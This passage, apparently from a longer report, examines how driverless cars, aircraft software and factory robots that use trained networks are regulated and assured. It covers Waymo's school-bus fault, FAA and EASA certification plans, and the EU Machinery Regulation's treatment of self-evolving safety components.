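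Human drivers also break this rule often. Waymo's safety chief has pointed out that Austin used to record over 10,000 violations by them a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody can say whether human drivers or Waymo's cars do it more often without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. But a software release can give three thousand cars the same bad habit within weeks, whereas one driver's habit stays with that driver. Waymo's excellent crash statistics didn't reveal the problem because no collision occurred.

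### Arguments over explicit layers

Supporters of end-to-end driving can cite the Tempe crash as an example. Because the software classified objects before predicting their motion, it had to choose a label such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", and a hand-written rule then discarded everything it had observed. A network trained as a whole could have used the fact that something was moving into the road, whatever it was. But it would have had to learn to do this, and recordings of ordinary driving rarely include people wheeling bicycles across fast roads at night.

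They also argue that nobody can write a full set of rules for good driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, has used the example of a large puddle in the road, where it may be sensible to swing briefly into the oncoming lane if it is empty. A rule against entering that lane would forbid this, and programmers would need to write an exception for every such case, whereas a network can learn to weigh the options from millions of human decisions. The racing drones support this somewhat, since they flew better once their designers stopped imposing a path. But people also roll through stop signs and follow too closely, and a network that imitates them may learn to do the same. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into opposing lanes. Those cars had human supervisors,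 so the reports do not show how often the software would fail on its own.

The argument for explicit layers rests on the few rules that have no sensible exceptions. For example, a car should not pass a stopped school bus, and a separate check can enforce this even after engineers retrain the network. When the rule fails, they can state the correction in one sentence, as Waymo did. With a single network, they would add examples of school buses to the training data and hope that its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

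However, each added rule can conflict with existing ones. The school-bus fault arose from a conflict between two sensible aims, staying out of a bus's way and stopping for it. A check is also less independent of the planner than it looks if both use the same picture of the world. A check for school buses would not have helped on 12 January, because the uncertainty was about whether the bus's signals were on.

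A separate layer seems worth having where it protects against a simple, serious danger and has its own means of detecting it, as Volvo's emergency braking did. Such a layer can be added to an end-to-end network as easily as to a modular system. It does not determine the right action in most driving situations, which depends on judgement and can't be described by a short rule.

### Permission to drive

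The United States does not approve driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA acts when it suspects a defect, as it did with the school buses. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB recommended requiring companies that test automated cars to submit a safety assessment, which was then voluntary, but it has no power to enforce its recommendations. The states decide who may operate driverless cars. Arizona had no safety-focused application process at the time of the crash, while California requires permits for testing and for commercial service. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

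European countries ask for evidence of safety before they allow self-driving cars on the road. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require an approval authority to examine the manufacturer's safety analysis and risk-management procedures and to test the vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's statistics. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Neither set of rules requires a modular system, so a manufacturer may use a single end-to-end network if it can make a convincing case for its safety.

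Waymo's record near schools is likely to raise the question of what counts as careful driving. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is also asking how the car is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, according to Blad. A cautious driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might already have been driving more slowly.

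Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began to offer some rides without one in January 2026. Waymo, which operates on a much larger scale, was already driving over 4 million miles a week when it published its figures for the first 170 million miles. In October 2026 Claims Journal reported plans to increase Waymo's fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If its mileage grew in proportion, its cars would drive about 20 million miles in the first week of a fault like the one in the August 2025 release.

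## Rules that limit learning in machines and aircraft

Makers of airliners, and of some factory machines in Europe, have to present evidence of safety before they sell their products, unlike carmakers in the United States. The rules on acceptable evidence therefore determine where they can use a learned component. Aviation authorities are working out how to approve frozen networks and have put off dealing with software that keeps learning in service. The EU's new machinery rules allow both, but require an outside check on some learned software that protects people.

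### Code that must trace to a requirement

Airborne software normally follows DO-178C, an industry standard accepted by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Suppose a requirement states that a warning must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A programmer writes:

if gear_up and height < 500, sound the warning

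The developers record which requirement this line implements and which tests check it. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here. The warning should sound with the gear up at 400 feet, but not with the gear down at 400 feet or with the gear up at 600. If the developers can't trace a line to a requirement, they have to justify it or remove it.

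A trained network can pass this kind of check without anyone having checked its behaviour. The program that runs one of the small collision-avoidance networks is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. A single input will usually exercise every line, because some of the 300 units will be active and others inactive. This would be true even if the network's thousands of parameters were random numbers. The network's behaviour comes from those parameters, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them.

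The FAA acknowledges in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing practices do not cover the data-driven side of machine learning. Its *Technical Discipline* page states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This gap is serious because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates that airliners need. Traditional assurance made up for that in part by tracing each line of code to a requirement.

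### Learned and learning software in aviation

In August 2024 the FAA released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. One of its principles distinguishes "learned AI" from "learning AI". According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learned AI is static in its operating environment, like a frozen policy, while learning AI continues to adapt. The FAA is concerned that this adaptation may degrade these systems' performance, "weakening their original safety profile".

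The roadmap is a plan and does not itself approve or ban anything. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA intended to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early, and to take part directly in their projects because they are novel. A developer with a frozen network can therefore try to agree on suitable evidence with the FAA. *Static vs. Dynamic*, by the commentator flyingforaliving, interprets the roadmap as a refusal of networks that keep learning, for now and perhaps for years. That is one person's interpretation, but it fits the FAA's stated concern. The route for frozen networks was also unsettled in late 2025, when an industry panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) was still discussing how to make certification possible.

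EASA sorts machine learning applications into three levels by how much the software does. Level 1 software assists people, Level 2 software collaborates with them, and Level 3 software is more autonomous. EASA has published a concept paper on the first two levels, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The agency has so far written its guidance for models that engineers train and freeze before approval, and has left models that keep learning in service for later.

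In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications deal with Levels 1 and 2 and cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Engineers usually count reinforcement learning, which produced the racing drones' policies, as a third kind, and a network that flew an airliner without a pilot would be beyond Level 2 however it was trained.

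In a 2026 paper for heads of civil aviation authorities, EASA says a developer must show that the system works safely within a "declared operational domain", that the training data represent that domain, and that the exact version in use is under control. The racing policy that crashed after someone added a gate to its usual route shows why the domain matters. Version control is the harder condition to meet for software that keeps learning, because the version changes in service.

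### Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots but not aircraft, most road vehicles or military machines.

For most machines, manufacturers assess their own designs, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. For six categories, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also lists safety components whose safety functions depend on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The last category covers machines with built-in systems whose safety functions depend on the same kind of behaviour.

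A manufacturer in these categories can choose between three procedures. The notified body can examine the design as a type, after which the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. Alternatively, the notified body can approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify a single machine. Manufacturers of some other risky machines can still assess themselves if they follow the EU's recognised standards, but this option does not exist for learned safety components.

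The definition of a safety function therefore matters. The European Union defines it as a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A light curtain that stops a press when a hand enters has a safety function, while the program that decides which part to press next does not.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also meet design requirements, even if the learned part has no safety function. They must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. If safety software makes decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must be kept for a year. Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it will do and why. These requirements fairly closely match provable bounds, traceable cause and foreseeable action. Another clause forbids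 any machine's parameters to change "in an uncontrolled way" if this could be dangerous. It would apply even to a factory machine that uses no machine learning but has a self-adjusting gain like the X-15's.

### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

The Regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving behaviour". In ordinary language, a network whose parameters no longer change does not evolve. Other passages support this reading. The rules on risk assessment, as IBF Solutions quotes them, refer to hazards that arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The preamble also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving".

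But that exemption also requires that the software be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition because it can no longer learn, but arguably fails the second because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. The preamble's reasons for requiring outside assessment include dependence on data and opacity, which both apply fully to a frozen network. A European Commission paper from the preparation of the reform raised the concern that manufacturers might be unable to assess the risks of machine learning completely before sale, and this applies to frozen networks too.

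The certification company Intertek (2025) concludes that the Regulation covers frozen networks, because it concerns how a system acquired its behaviour, not when. Intertek sells help with compliance, so it benefits from a broad reading. It also cites "expert interpretations" without naming the experts.

The Commission is preparing a guide that could clarify the point. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a first set of chapters came out in the autumn of 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI-based safety functions by October. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still disagree with it.

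The literal wording seems to favour excluding frozen networks, but the stated purpose favours including them. A manufacturer that relies on the literal reading may have to withdraw a product later, so cautious companies will probably go to a notified body anyway.

### Robots after the 2026 changes to the AI Act

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety component was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

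EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions for about a year and a half.

An AI component in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine requires third-party assessment. The dispute over whether frozen networks are self-evolving therefore affects both the assessment and the high-risk requirements due in 2028. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, and nothing else about the machine requires third-party assessment, the manufacturer may avoid both.

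Aviation already had this indirect arrangement. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but the aviation authorities remain in charge.

### A factory arm with a learned grasp

Suppose a robot arm picks metal parts out of a bin. A frozen network uses the camera image to select a grasp for each part and a motion to reach it. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a conventional safety controller limits the arm's speed based on that distance.

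ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, which now includes guidance on working near people that used to be in a separate document. One of its methods is to keep enough distance for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. A simplified version of the calculation is

S = 1.6(t + s) + vt + vs/2 + m

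Here S is the required distance in metres, 1.6 metres per second is an assumed walking speed, v is the arm's speed, t is its reaction time, s is its braking time, and m allows for measurement errors. If t = 0.1 s, m = 0.2 m and the arm takes 0.3 s to brake from 1 metre per second, the required distance at that speed is 1.09 metres. At 2 metres per second, braking takes twice as long and the required distance is 2.12 metres. If the network outputs a speed of 2 metres per second while someone is standing 1.5 metres away, the controller reduces it to about 1.4 metres per second.

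None of this depends on how the network generates the arm's movements, so engineers can retrain it without recalculating the distance. The table shows how the rules apply to this arm and three variations, assuming that nothing else about the machine requires a notified body.

| Component | Role under ISO 10218:2025 | Third-party assessment | High-risk AI requirements from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
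| Frozen grasping network | Part of the task, within the safety limits | No | Probably not |
| Grasping network that keeps learning | The same | No, but the design requirements for self-evolving machines apply | Probably not |
| Conventional speed controller | Safety function | No | No |
| Frozen network that detects people, replacing the scanner | Safety function | Disputed | Depends on the same dispute |
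| Network that detects people and keeps learning | Safety function | Yes | Yes |

The grasping network can still cause harm. If a part slips from the gripper at a height of one metre while the arm is moving at 2 metres per second, it lands about 0.9 metres away. The Machinery Regulation requires particular attention to parts that fall or fly off, so the manufacturer has to assess this risk whether or not the grasp was learned. Under the preamble to the 2026 amendment, systems intended solely for automation or better performance do not count as having a safety function, but the amendment's definition of a safety component still includes anything whose failure endangers people. A manufacturer that wants to keep the grasping network outside that definition has a good reason to add a fence or a conventional grip sensor, so that a bad grasp can't hurt anyone.

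### Unassessable hazards and excluded improvements

Supporters of strict rules argue that nobody should have to depend for protection on software whose risks the manufacturer cannot assess. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* applies this argument to factory workers, who may be injured or killed if a learned safety system fails, and says investigators should be able to trace such failures. The article objects to the 2026 change, as does the digital rights group EDRi in *AI Omnibus deal*.

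The technical part of this argument has good support. The X-15's gain changer worked well on most flights but made opposite errors on a single flight, and Waymo's August 2025 release triggered a fault in a feature that nobody had changed. But these cases concern aircraft and cars. The EU listed learned safety components because of their characteristics, without an accident record to justify it. The Regulation permits this when risk assessment methods are uncertain. That is reasonable for a new technology, but it means the size of the danger is unknown.

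The argument against outside assessment is that it takes time and money and may keep a better safety system off the market. A laser scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can miss someone leaning over that plane, whereas a network with several cameras might not. About 98 percent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Regulation's preamble, and assessment fees are a heavier burden for them. The trade body IoT M2M Council, in *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, welcomes the 2026 change as a simpler path for robots that work alongside people.

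There is plenty of evidence that learned components can perform better in walking and racing, but much less that they can do so in safety functions. The final collision-avoidance networks were only about as safe as the table they replaced. Neither supporters nor critics of such rules seem to have measured how many safer machines the rules have kept out of use, or how many accidents they have prevented.

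For factory machines, it may be possible to collect the required evidence. By the 3/N rule, a company that wants to show that its learned detector misses fewer than one approaching person in a million needs 3 million approaches without a miss. At 1,000 approaches a day, this would take one factory about eight years, but a hundred factories would need only a month. The conventional scanner could stay in control throughout, so nobody's safety would depend on the new detector. The test works only if the network stays frozen and something other than the detector reliably records each approach. In aviation, the required failure rates are too low to test this way. The authorities' caution therefore holds developers back less than it seems to, because even under looser rules they could not show that a learned system was safe enough without a new method of assurance.

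The EU can also revise its list of machines. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), member states had to submit accident data by July 2025 and must do so every five years, after which the Commission has a year to propose changes. The first deadline fell 18 months before the Regulation applies, so the 2030 round will be the first to include data on machines assessed under it.
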